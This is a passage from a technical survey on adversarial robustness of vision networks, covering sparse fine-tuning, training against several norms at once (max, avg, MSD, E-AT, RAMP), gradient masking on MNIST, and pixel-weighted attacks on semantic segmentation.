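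On ImageNet, transformers have no clear advantage over modern convolutional networks. Among networks with up to about 110 million parameters, the best vision transformers and the best ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks that borrow design ideas from transformers, both reach around 55% robust accuracy. A ResNet-50 reaches about 35%. The successful recipes for both types start from weights that were well pretrained without adversarial examples, and they need only two attack steps per update.

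Training on far more data gives higher robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% ℓ∞ robust accuracy under AutoAttack, apparently at the usual 4/255, for a billion-parameter transformer (ViT-g) trained on a billion web images (DataComp-1B). Most of the training used small images and weak attacks to limit compute, and a shorter final stage used larger images and stronger attacks. The result is nine points above the MeanSparse entry, but the developers measured it themselves.

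### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Few people can afford a run of that size. A cheaper option is to adversarially train a large pretrained network on the target dataset for a few dozen epochs. Memory is then often the constraint, since updating every weight means storing its gradient and the optimiser's running values for it.

LoRA, a common way to save memory, freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each chosen weight matrix. SAFT, the method Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) present in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, instead updates a small share of the original weights.

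1. Train adversarially for one epoch and record the average size of each weight's gradient on attacked images.
2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest averages, searching only the main matrices of a transformer.
3. Return to the pretrained network and train it adversarially, updating only the selected weights.

They began with ordinary ImageNet weights and used a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

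| Network and dataset | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09% / 40.53% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.29% / 29.85% | 67.37% / 33.20% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14% / 22.58% | 60.78% / 19.76% | 62.60% / 21.80% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 58.82% / 14.92% | 55.53% / 4.89% | 54.40% / 14.34% |

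SAFT is more robust than LoRA in every row, and LoRA almost fails on Tiny-ImageNet. SAFT always has lower clean accuracy than training all the weights. Its robust accuracy is higher in the first row, but by less than half a point, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues describe the robustness gap on ViT-S and Swin-B as about one point, but in their results it ranges from 1.1 to 2.7 points, depending on the attack.

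Robust accuracy depends heavily on which weights are updated. Under 20-step PGD, updating a random 5% of ViT-B's weights gave 11.92% robust accuracy, choosing the 5% by their gradients on clean images gave 25.36%, and SAFT's selection gave 44.41%. Updating only 1% of the weights, selected by SAFT, came within 0.4 points of full training under AutoAttack. The best choice changes during training, and by the tenth epoch a fresh selection shared only 56% of its weights with the original one.

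On ViT-B, the method modestly reduced peak memory, from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. Training for 40 epochs took about 4.8 hours, roughly as long as full training, because the method still computes every gradient before discarding most of them. LoRA needed 6.13 GiB and 7.1 hours. The memory saving should be larger for bigger networks, where weights take up a larger share of memory.

None of these networks is very robust by current standards. A well-tuned ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 alone reaches about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2, the same size as this ViT-B, reaches 71.31% with synthetic images and much longer training. Starting from weights that are already robust also helps. On RobustBench, an XCiT-S12, a small transformer trained adversarially on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, has 90.06% clean and 56.14% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy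 is about 16 points higher than that of the ViT-S with all its weights updated, although the two networks also differ in design.

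## Training against several kinds of perturbation at once

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a WRN-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 65.6% under ℓ∞ attacks but only 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12. Real attackers have no reason to keep to one norm. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, no single network can resist several kinds of perturbation.

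### Average and union risk

Suppose there are n kinds of perturbation, and S_i is the set of changes that kind i allows. Write R(f; S_i) for the error rate of a classifier f when the attacker makes the worst change in S_i. Tramèr and Boneh combine these error rates in two ways:

R_avg(f) = (1/n) · Σ_i R(f; S_i)

R_max(f) = R(f; S_1 ∪ … ∪ S_n)

R_avg is the average risk. R_max is the union risk, the error rate when the attacker can choose the kind of perturbation for each input. Union robust accuracy is 1 − R_max.

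Suppose a network withstands ℓ∞ attacks on 60 of 100 images and ℓ1 attacks on 60 of the same 100. The average risk is 40% however the two sets of 60 overlap. If the sets are identical, union robust accuracy is 60%. If they overlap as little as possible, the network withstands both attacks on only 20 images, and union robust accuracy is 20%. The union risk is never lower than the average risk, and it is the better measure of security.

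Combining two specialists doesn't automatically help. An ensemble of one classifier that resists ℓ∞ changes and another that resists ℓ1 changes may resist neither.

### Why ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier has a lower average risk than one that ignores its input. With two equally common classes, this means that every classifier has an average risk of at least 1/2.

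They found such a pair in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable input, x_0, that equals the class y with probability p, and d weak inputs with mean ηy. They proved in their first theorem that ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and ℓ1 changes of up to 2 are mutually exclusive.

The proof needs only one change of each kind.

1. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak input. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy and leaves x_0 alone.
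2. The ℓ1 attacker subtracts 2x_0 from the reliable input. This reverses its sign and leaves the weak inputs alone.

An example of class +1 after the ℓ∞ change has the same distribution as an example of class −1 after the ℓ1 change. In both cases, the reliable input is +1 with probability p and the weak inputs have mean −η. For class −1, the reliable input was −1 with probability p before the ℓ1 change flipped it, and the weak inputs already had mean −η.

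Let a be the share of such examples that the classifier labels +1. By the same reasoning, class −1 after the ℓ∞ change and class +1 after the ℓ1 change have identical distributions too. Let b be the share of these that the classifier labels +1. Then

accuracy under the ℓ∞ change = ½ · (a + 1 − b)

accuracy under the ℓ1 change = ½ · (b + 1 − a).

The two accuracies add up to 1, so the average error is one half. The worst changes within the two budgets cause at least as much error as these, which proves the theorem.

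With p = 0.9, 100 weak inputs and η = 0.2, the budgets are 0.4 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1. Three simple classifiers have the following worst-case errors.

| Classifier | Error, ℓ∞ | Error, ℓ1 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable input alone | 10% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Average of the weak inputs | 97.7% | 3.6% | 0.51 |
| Same answer for every input | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The ℓ1 attacker can use its whole budget on the reliable input and reverse it. If it spreads the same budget over the weak inputs, it lowers their average only from 0.20 to 0.18. The ℓ∞ attacker can reverse only the weak inputs. One of the attackers can therefore override whichever inputs the classifier uses.

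The argument also works for other pairs of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. It requires budgets large enough to reverse each group of inputs. Tramèr and Boneh also stress that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so the theorem may explain conflicts between norms on photographs but doesn't prove them unavoidable.

### Rotations and translations

Small rotations and translations conflict with ℓ∞ noise in a similar way. To show this, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the model's inputs on a grid and let the reliable input vary a little around y. Rearranging the weak inputs does not help the attacker, because they all have the same distribution, but the attacker can move the reliable input to one of N positions and hide it among them. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 49.

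A classifier can defend itself by ignoring those N positions and averaging the rest, but then ℓ∞ noise defeats it. If it relies on the reliable input instead, it has to find that input first. The second theorem says that the average risk is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as N grows. Tramèr and Boneh also worked out one case numerically, with at least 200 weak inputs, η = 2/√d and N = 49. One classifier has less than 10% error under ℓ∞ noise, and another has less than 10% under rotations and translations. Any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

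### Attackers who mix perturbations

Under union risk, the attacker chooses one kind of perturbation for each input. Tramèr and Boneh also consider affine attacks, which combine two kinds on the same input, using a share β of one budget and a share 1 − β of the other. For example, an attacker might rotate an image by half the permitted angle and then add noise of half the permitted size.

For a linear classifier and two norm balls, mixing gains the attacker nothing. If r_1 and r_2 are changes from the two balls and w holds the classifier's weights, then

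w·(β·r_1 + (1 − β)·r_2) = β·(w·r_1) + (1 − β)·(w·r_2),

which can't exceed the larger of w·r_1 and w·r_2. The attacker does at least as well by using the better of the two changes at full strength.

Nonlinear classifiers lack this protection. Tramèr and Boneh give an example in the same model, with η = 2/√d, an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η, an ℓ1 budget of 3 and p ≈ 0.977. A nonlinear classifier that adds the sign of the reliable input to a weighted sum of the weak ones has a union risk of at most 35%. But a mixed attack can use a third of the ℓ1 budget to set the reliable input to zero and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to move the mean of the weak inputs to zero. Nothing in the input then depends on the class, so every classifier has an error of at least 50%.

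An attack that mixes ℓ∞ noise with rotations and translations can be stronger than either kind of attack alone, even against a linear classifier. Moving the reliable input to a nearby position may do as much damage as moving it further, and the attacker can then use the rest of the budget for noise.

### The "max" and "avg" strategies

Each of the two kinds of risk has its own training strategy. Both strategies run every attack on each training image. The "max" strategy then trains on whichever attacked version has the highest loss, to reduce the union risk. The "avg" strategy trains on all the versions and averages their losses. With three kinds of perturbation, either strategy takes about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

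Plain ℓ1 PGD is too slow for training, because ten steps change at most ten of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh replaced it with the sparse ℓ1 descent attack (SLIDE), which updates many values at once.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image.
2. Keep the entries whose absolute size reaches the q-th percentile, skipping values that are already fully dark or bright and can't move further.
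3. Replace each kept entry with its sign, and divide by the number of kept entries so that the step has an ℓ1 norm of 1.
4. Multiply by the step size, add the result to the perturbation and project it back onto the ℓ1 ball.

At q = 99%, one step changes about 31 values of a CIFAR-10 image. When Tramèr and Boneh kept q fixed during training, the network overfitted to the attack and did not become robust in general. So for each attack they drew q at random between 80% and 99.5%, which changes from 15 to about 600 values per step. They also needed 20 steps, compared with ten for ℓ∞.

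### What robustness to two attacks costs on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh trained the same wide network that Mądry and colleagues used, with perturbation budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 in ℓ1, and tested it on 1,000 images.

| Training | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ1 | Union robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
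| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If robustness to one norm did not reduce robustness to the other, a single network could match each single-norm network on the norm it was trained for. Its union robust accuracy would then be at most 66.2%, the lower of those two scores. The "max" network's union accuracy is five points below that limit and eight points above that of the best single-norm network. The difference between "max" and "avg" is too small to mean much on 1,000 images.

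The "max" network's two robust accuracies average 64.1%, only three points above its union robust accuracy, so for most images the network resists both attacks or neither. Both networks trained on two attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that these networks memorised more because they couldn't learn features that resist both kinds of change.

For rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels combined with ℓ∞ noise, the "max" network had a union robust accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 8.7% for a network trained on ℓ∞ noise alone. Mixed attacks lowered the accuracy of the "max" networks further.

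| Dataset and perturbations | One kind per image | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Tramèr and Boneh think the last row agrees with the linear result, in which mixing two norms adds nothing. The mixed attack lowered accuracy by three points, so the network isn't exactly linear around the images, but the drops with rotations are several times larger. Union robust accuracy for noise and rotations doesn't cover an attacker who uses both on the same picture.

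### Threshold filters on MNIST

Models trained against several kinds of perturbation fell furthest short of models trained against only one on MNIST. For that dataset, Tramèr and Boneh trained against all three norms, with budgets of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1.

| Training | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ1 | Union robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
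| ℓ2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| All three, "avg" | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| All three, "max" | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

Only about half the digits are still classified correctly under attack, although the specialists' scores suggest that 71.8% is possible. Part of the cause is gradient masking. The network trained on ℓ∞ changes alone kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but 14.0% under an ℓ2 attack that uses only the predicted labels. For ℓ1 changes, its accuracy was 66.9% under SLIDE and 15.0% under a label-only attack.

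Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the network's first layer. Three of its filters each have one large weight and act as thresholds on a single pixel:

z = ReLU( α · (x − 0.3) ), with α > 0, or the same with 0.7 in place of 0.3.

Most MNIST pixels are background with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise such a pixel to at most 0.3, so the filter's output stays at 0. The filter is a sound defence against ℓ∞ noise on nearly black-and-white images.

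An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise 16 background pixels to 0.5, and each raised pixel switches a filter on. But the filter's gradient is zero until the pixel passes 0.3, so it gives PGD no information about which pixels to raise. The loss is flat around the clean image and rises in steps farther away, but attacks that don't use gradients can find those steps.

The networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training then failed, so the training loss fell without a matching gain in robustness. This shows that adversarial training can produce gradient masking even when it uses a strong many-step attack.

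The networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone did not do this, although it would have lowered their training loss. Under ℓ2 PGD, the ℓ∞ network was 78.1% accurate and the ℓ2 network was 74.7% accurate. Training on ℓ2 had found a solution that was worse by its own objective but gave real robustness. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that don't use gradients, or extending certified training to several norms, but both would take a lot of computation.

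### Multi steepest descent

The "max" strategy runs a separate attack for each norm and compares only the final results. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter argue that the attack should compare the norms at every step. Their attack, multi steepest descent (MSD), repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation δ.
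2. Take one ℓ∞ step, one ℓ2 step and one ℓ1 step from δ, and project each result onto the ball for its norm.
3. Compute the loss for all three and continue from the one with the highest loss.

The three candidates share one gradient, so training takes about twice as much computation as with a single norm, while "max" takes nearly three times as much. The final perturbation always lies in at least one of the balls.

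Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. MSD had a union robust accuracy of 47.0%, against 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". On MNIST, MSD had 58.4%, "avg" 34.9% and "max" 42.1%. MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of the settings they tried gave MSD a robust accuracy above 50%, while only 10% brought "max" above 40%. Changing the relative step sizes could reduce the number of threshold filters that MSD learned, but it had almost no effect on the other two methods.

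Maini and colleagues also compared MSD with the published figures of Tramèr and Boneh at the same budgets. MSD led by 65.2% to 52.4% on MNIST and by 63.2% to 61.1% on CIFAR-10, but the tests were not equally strong. Maini and colleagues ran each attack on MSD only once because they believed Tramèr and Boneh had done the same, but Tramèr and Boneh report 40 restarts for their main gradient attacks on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. With ten restarts and a wider set of attacks, the same MSD network fell from 65.2% to 58.4% on MNIST, which would halve its lead. The two-point lead on CIFAR-10 could disappear.

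Croce and Hein later trained ResNet-18 networks with each method under equal conditions and found no such lead. "Max" reached a union robust accuracy of 44.0% and MSD reached 43.9%. The earlier "max" network was especially weak against ℓ1 attacks, so poor training against that norm probably explains much of MSD's lead over it.

### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein found a way to drop the ℓ2 attack from the three. If a linear classifier withstands every change in the ℓ1 ball and every change in the ℓ∞ ball, then by the argument about mixed attacks it also withstands every mixture of the two. These mixtures fill the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex shape that contains both, and the hull can hold a much larger ℓ2 ball than the union can.

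For CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 12 in ℓ1, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union has a radius of about 0.22. Inside the hull, the radius is approximately

√(ε_1 · ε_∞) = √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61.

The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lies between these values. A linear classifier that resists perturbations in the two extreme norms therefore also resists ℓ2 perturbations, without being trained on them.

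Networks seem to behave similarly. Croce and Hein trained networks with pairs of budgets that kept the hull's radius at about 0.61 but changed the radius inside the union from 0.13 to 0.44, and the networks' ℓ2 robustness hardly varied.

Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), runs either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch. It chooses ℓ1 with probability

e_1 / (e_1 + e_∞),

where e_1 and e_∞ are running averages of the training error under each attack. If the errors are 60% and 40%, ℓ1 gets 60% of the batches. One update takes about as much computation as with a single norm.

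E-AT can also be applied to a network that has already been trained. Croce and Hein took a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ alone and trained it with E-AT for three more epochs. The table compares the result with full training from random weights, at budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

| Training | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ1 | Union | Union after fine-tuning | Seconds per epoch |
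|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | – | 151 |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| "avg" | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 40.6% | 479 |
| "max" | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 42.2% | 160 |

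(The first five columns of figures are for full training. The times come from the fine-tuning runs, apart from the first row, which gives ordinary ℓ∞ training.)

After fine-tuning, E-AT, "max" and MSD differ by no more than the variation between runs, and E-AT takes about a third as long as "max". With full training, "max" and MSD are about 1.5 points ahead of E-AT. Even "max" is four points below the 48.1% reached by the model trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh measured a similar gap at smaller perturbation budgets.

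Fine-tuning makes multi-norm training practical for large networks. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union robust accuracy of the WRN-70-16 from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 255 in ℓ1, one epoch raised the union robust accuracy of a small XCiT transformer from 2.7% to 26.7% and that of a ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7%. The starting network must already be robust in some norm, because fine-tuning an ordinary network gave low clean accuracy and poor robustness.

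A network can lose robustness just as quickly. After three epochs of fine-tuning on ℓ1 attacks alone, the WRN-70-16's accuracy reached 70.2% under ℓ1 attacks but fell to 33.9% under ℓ∞ attacks.

### RAMP

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tried to reduce that loss. They saw ℓ∞ robustness drop sharply within the first epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 examples, so they added a penalty that ties the network's answers under the two attacks together. For each batch, RAMP makes both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 version of every image. Its loss is

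L = L_max + λ · KL( p_∞ ‖ p_1 ).

L_max is the loss of the "max" strategy over the two versions. The second term compares the class probabilities under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, but only for images the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. It pushes the network to give the same correct answer to the ℓ1 version, rather than gaining ℓ1 robustness on some images by losing ℓ∞ robustness on others.

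When the network starts from random weights, RAMP also uses ordinary training. In every epoch, the trainer makes two copies of the network, trains one on clean images and the other on attacked ones, and computes the cosine between the two weight changes for each layer. If the cosine is positive, the layer's update is half the adversarial change plus half the clean change scaled by the cosine. If it is negative, the trainer discards the clean change. With ℓ∞ attacks alone, this method raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 47.4% to 48.3% and left clean accuracy about the same.

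Jiang and Singh compared the methods on ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights, with three sets of budgets. The figures are union robust accuracies.

| Budgets in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | E-AT | "max" | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 42.4% | 44.0% | 44.6% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% |

At the standard budgets in the second row, RAMP's lead over "max" is within the spread between runs. In the third row, E-AT does badly because the ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is far beyond the 0.61 that the convex hull covers. Croce and Hein recommend leaving out ℓ2 attacks only when the hull covers the ℓ2 budget, so the third row tests E-AT outside its intended range. For RAMP, Jiang and Singh instead choose the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes, which here are ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

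RAMP's lead over "max" nearly disappears in fine-tuning, where RAMP scored 60.1% and "max" 60.0% with the first set of budgets, and 36.9% and 36.6% with the third. For larger networks, Jiang and Singh compare RAMP only with E-AT. On the WRN-70-16, RAMP reached 53.3% and E-AT 51.6%.

On ImageNet, RAMP reached 29.1% with the XCiT and 20.9% with a ResNet-50, compared with 23.4% and 17.8% in the RAMP team's own runs of E-AT. Croce and Hein had reported higher E-AT results on the same two networks, 26.7% and 21.7%. Against those figures, RAMP leads by only 2.4 points on the XCiT and trails by 0.8 points on the ResNet-50. The two teams' tests were not identical, so the ranking on ImageNet is uncertain.

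### Results from 2026

*S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty based on second-order statistics of the network's weights. It claims state-of-the-art union robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 at the budgets in the first and third rows of the table above.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) instead changes the architecture to a mixture of experts, a network with several specialised parts and a router that selects which of them process each input. The experts come from a curve that connects trained networks in the space of possible weights. On CIFAR-100, its union robust accuracy over the three norms is 18.23%, against 15.21% for MSD and 15.86% for ERMC, another multi-norm defence. On ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, it reaches 39.65%, against 35.84% for MSD and 37.52% for ERMC. Switching between experts can make gradients misleading, so these results depend on how well the attacks handle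 the router.

These comparisons also depend on the strength of the ℓ1 attacks, which don't all work in the same way. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limited how far ℓ1 attacks could change any single pixel value, then looked for the lowest limit at which an attack keeps 95% of its successes. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the typical largest change to a pixel value fell from about 78/255 without a limit to 16/255 with one, at roughly the same ℓ1 size. Many ℓ1 attacks therefore don't need the few drastic changes that distinguish the ℓ1 ball from the ℓ∞ ball.

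The limits these attacks need vary with how the network was trained. On an MSD-trained network, SLIDE and APGD-ℓ1 (an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD) both needed a limit of 64/255. On an ℓ∞-trained XCiT for ImageNet, SLIDE kept its successes under a limit of 4/255, while APGD-ℓ1 needed unrestricted changes. Testing with only one of these attacks may give a misleading picture of how a network fails.

### Perturbations absent from training

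Training on some norms gives good protection against a norm that lies between them. When Maini and colleagues left ℓ2 out of MSD training on MNIST, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell by only two percentage points. Protection against perturbations of a different kind is harder to achieve.

Croce and Hein tested WRN-28-10 networks for CIFAR-10 on eight attacks that were not used to train any of them. Three change only a few pixels, a patch or a frame around the image. The other five optimise fog, snow, a striped noise pattern, elastic distortion or JPEG compression to cause errors. The table also gives accuracy on common corruptions, such as blur, which are not optimised to cause errors. The fifth row shows perceptual training, which is adversarial training with a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. The network in that row is a ResNet-50.

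| Training | Common corruptions | Adversarial fog | Adversarial JPEG | Average of eight attacks | Union of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 47.3% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 72.6% | 36.0% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 79.2% | 44.9% | 14.0% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 75.0% | 35.6% | 25.5% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Perceptual | 76.9% | 53.5% | 13.7% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
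| "max" | 71.3% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| MSD | 71.7% | 34.6% | 33.4% | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| E-AT | 71.3% | 34.8% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

E-AT's union score is nearly double the best score among networks not trained on several norms, but at least one attack still fools the E-AT network on 84% of the images. Multi-norm training helps greatly against adversarial JPEG compression but makes the network do worse than an ordinary one against adversarial fog.

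Jiang and Singh ran a similar test with six attacks, leaving out patches and frames. RAMP had a union score of 26.1%, "max" 24.4% and E-AT 21.9%, while training on ℓ∞ alone gave 19.1%. Multi-norm training had a much smaller advantage here than in Croce and Hein's test, so the size of the benefit depends on which attacks the tester picks.

Robustness to several norms doesn't guarantee robustness to common corruptions either. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, the ℓ2 network was the most accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at 82.7%, compared with 74.2% for MSD and 66.0% for ordinary training. Jiang and Singh's RAMP network reached 75.5%, which was lower than networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone. They also tested a network designed for natural corruptions, which classified 91.1% of the corrupted images correctly but had a union score of 0.0% on the six attacks.

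A defender who can't foresee every attack can instead update the network as new ones appear. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies this approach and tests it on CIFAR-10 against twelve kinds of attack, including spatial distortions, colour shifts and pixelation. Fine-tuning is fast enough to make such updates practical, but the trainer has to keep testing against the old attacks because training on a new one can undo earlier robustness. The WRN-70-16, for example, lost half its ℓ∞ robustness in three epochs of ℓ1 training.

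## Making semantic segmentation robust

The networks in the previous sections give one label to a whole image. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel with a class such as road, person or sky. Its uses include self-driving cars and medical imaging. Most segmentation networks combine a backbone, the feature-extracting part of an image classifier, with a decoder that uses the features to label each pixel.

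Segmentation networks take their backbone from a classifier, so we would expect them to be as easy to fool as classifiers. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) gives an example in which an attack made a network with ordinary training mislabel 99.18% of the pixels in a street scene. The attack changed no pixel value by more than 0.28/255, about a quarter of the smallest step an image file can store.

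### Pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the network labels correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well it finds one class s:

IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s)

TP_s is the number of pixels of class s that the network labels as s, FP_s is the number it wrongly labels as s, and FN_s is the number of pixels of class s that it misses. Testers usually add up these counts over the whole test set. The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average of IoU_s over all classes.

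Suppose a sign covers 10% of a picture and road covers the rest, and an attack makes the network label every pixel as road. Pixel accuracy is still 90%. The IoU is 90% for road and 0% for the sign, so mIoU is 45%, which makes the missed sign much harder to overlook.

You can't tell from an mIoU of 45% how much of the picture is mislabeled, though. Suppose instead that the network finds the sign but also mislabels road covering 31% of the picture as sign. The IoU is then 66% for road and 24% for the sign, so mIoU is again 45%, but pixel accuracy is only 69%.

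Most experiments use three datasets. Pascal-VOC has 21 classes including background, ADE20K has 151 including background, and Cityscapes consists of street scenes. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal-VOC validation set. A program that labelled every pixel as background would therefore have a pixel accuracy of 74% under any attack, but its mIoU would be 74% / 21 ≈ 3.5%.

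Researchers often exclude background pixels when scoring segmentation models. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, include them because a real attacker can change any part of the image. Including the background lowers the scores even without an attack. On ADE20K, an ordinary network's pixel accuracy falls from 80.2% to 75.5%, and its mIoU falls from 43.8% to 41.1%.

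### Why cross-entropy makes a weak attack

An attack on a segmentation network must use one perturbation to change as many labels as possible, often more than 100,000, while an attack on a classifier needs to change only one. The Pascal-VOC images in Croce and colleagues' tests measure 473×473 pixels, so each has 223,729 labels.

The obvious approach is to run PGD on the sum of the losses over all pixels a:

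max_δ Σ_a L( f(x + δ)_a, y_a ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

An attack that maximizes the sum of the pixels' cross-entropy losses works poorly. Each pixel contributes to the gradient of the sum, and the size of its contribution depends on the gradient of its loss with respect to its own logits. With two classes, this gradient has length √2 · (1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The length is 0.14 for a pixel that the network still labels correctly with p_y = 0.9, and 1.40 for one that it already labels wrongly with p_y = 0.01. The attack therefore gives about ten times as much weight to the pixel it has already flipped as to the one it still has to flip. Croce and colleagues prove bounds that show the same pattern for any number of classes.

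Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising the total loss on pixels the network already misclassifies. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) say in *TsallisPGD* that weak attacks of this kind misled early researchers into thinking segmentation networks were naturally more robust than classifiers.

### Giving the pixels different weights

Better attacks reduce the influence of pixels that are already wrong. SegPGD, which Gu and colleagues published in 2022, multiplies the cross-entropy of each correctly labelled pixel by 1 − λ and that of each mislabelled pixel by λ. At step t of T,

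λ = (t − 1) / (2T).

The attack starts by giving no weight to misclassified pixels, then gradually increases their weight until it almost equals that of the correctly classified pixels. This increase is meant to keep misclassified pixels from becoming correctly classified again.

CosPGD, from 2023, sets the weight by how closely the network's output for a pixel matches the correct answer. It applies the sigmoid function σ to every logit, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and uses the weight

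σ(u_y) / ‖σ(u)‖₂,

where u is the list of logits for the pixel and u_y the logit of the correct class. This is the cosine similarity between the squeezed logits and a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

Croce and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. Let e be the list with a 1 for the correct class, p the predicted probabilities and m the average of the two. The loss is

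JS = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(e ‖ m).

It never exceeds log 2, so no single pixel can dominate the sum. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

½ · p_y · log( (1 + p_y) / p_y ),

which goes to zero as p_y does. The attack gradually loses interest in a pixel as the network becomes more confident in a wrong label.

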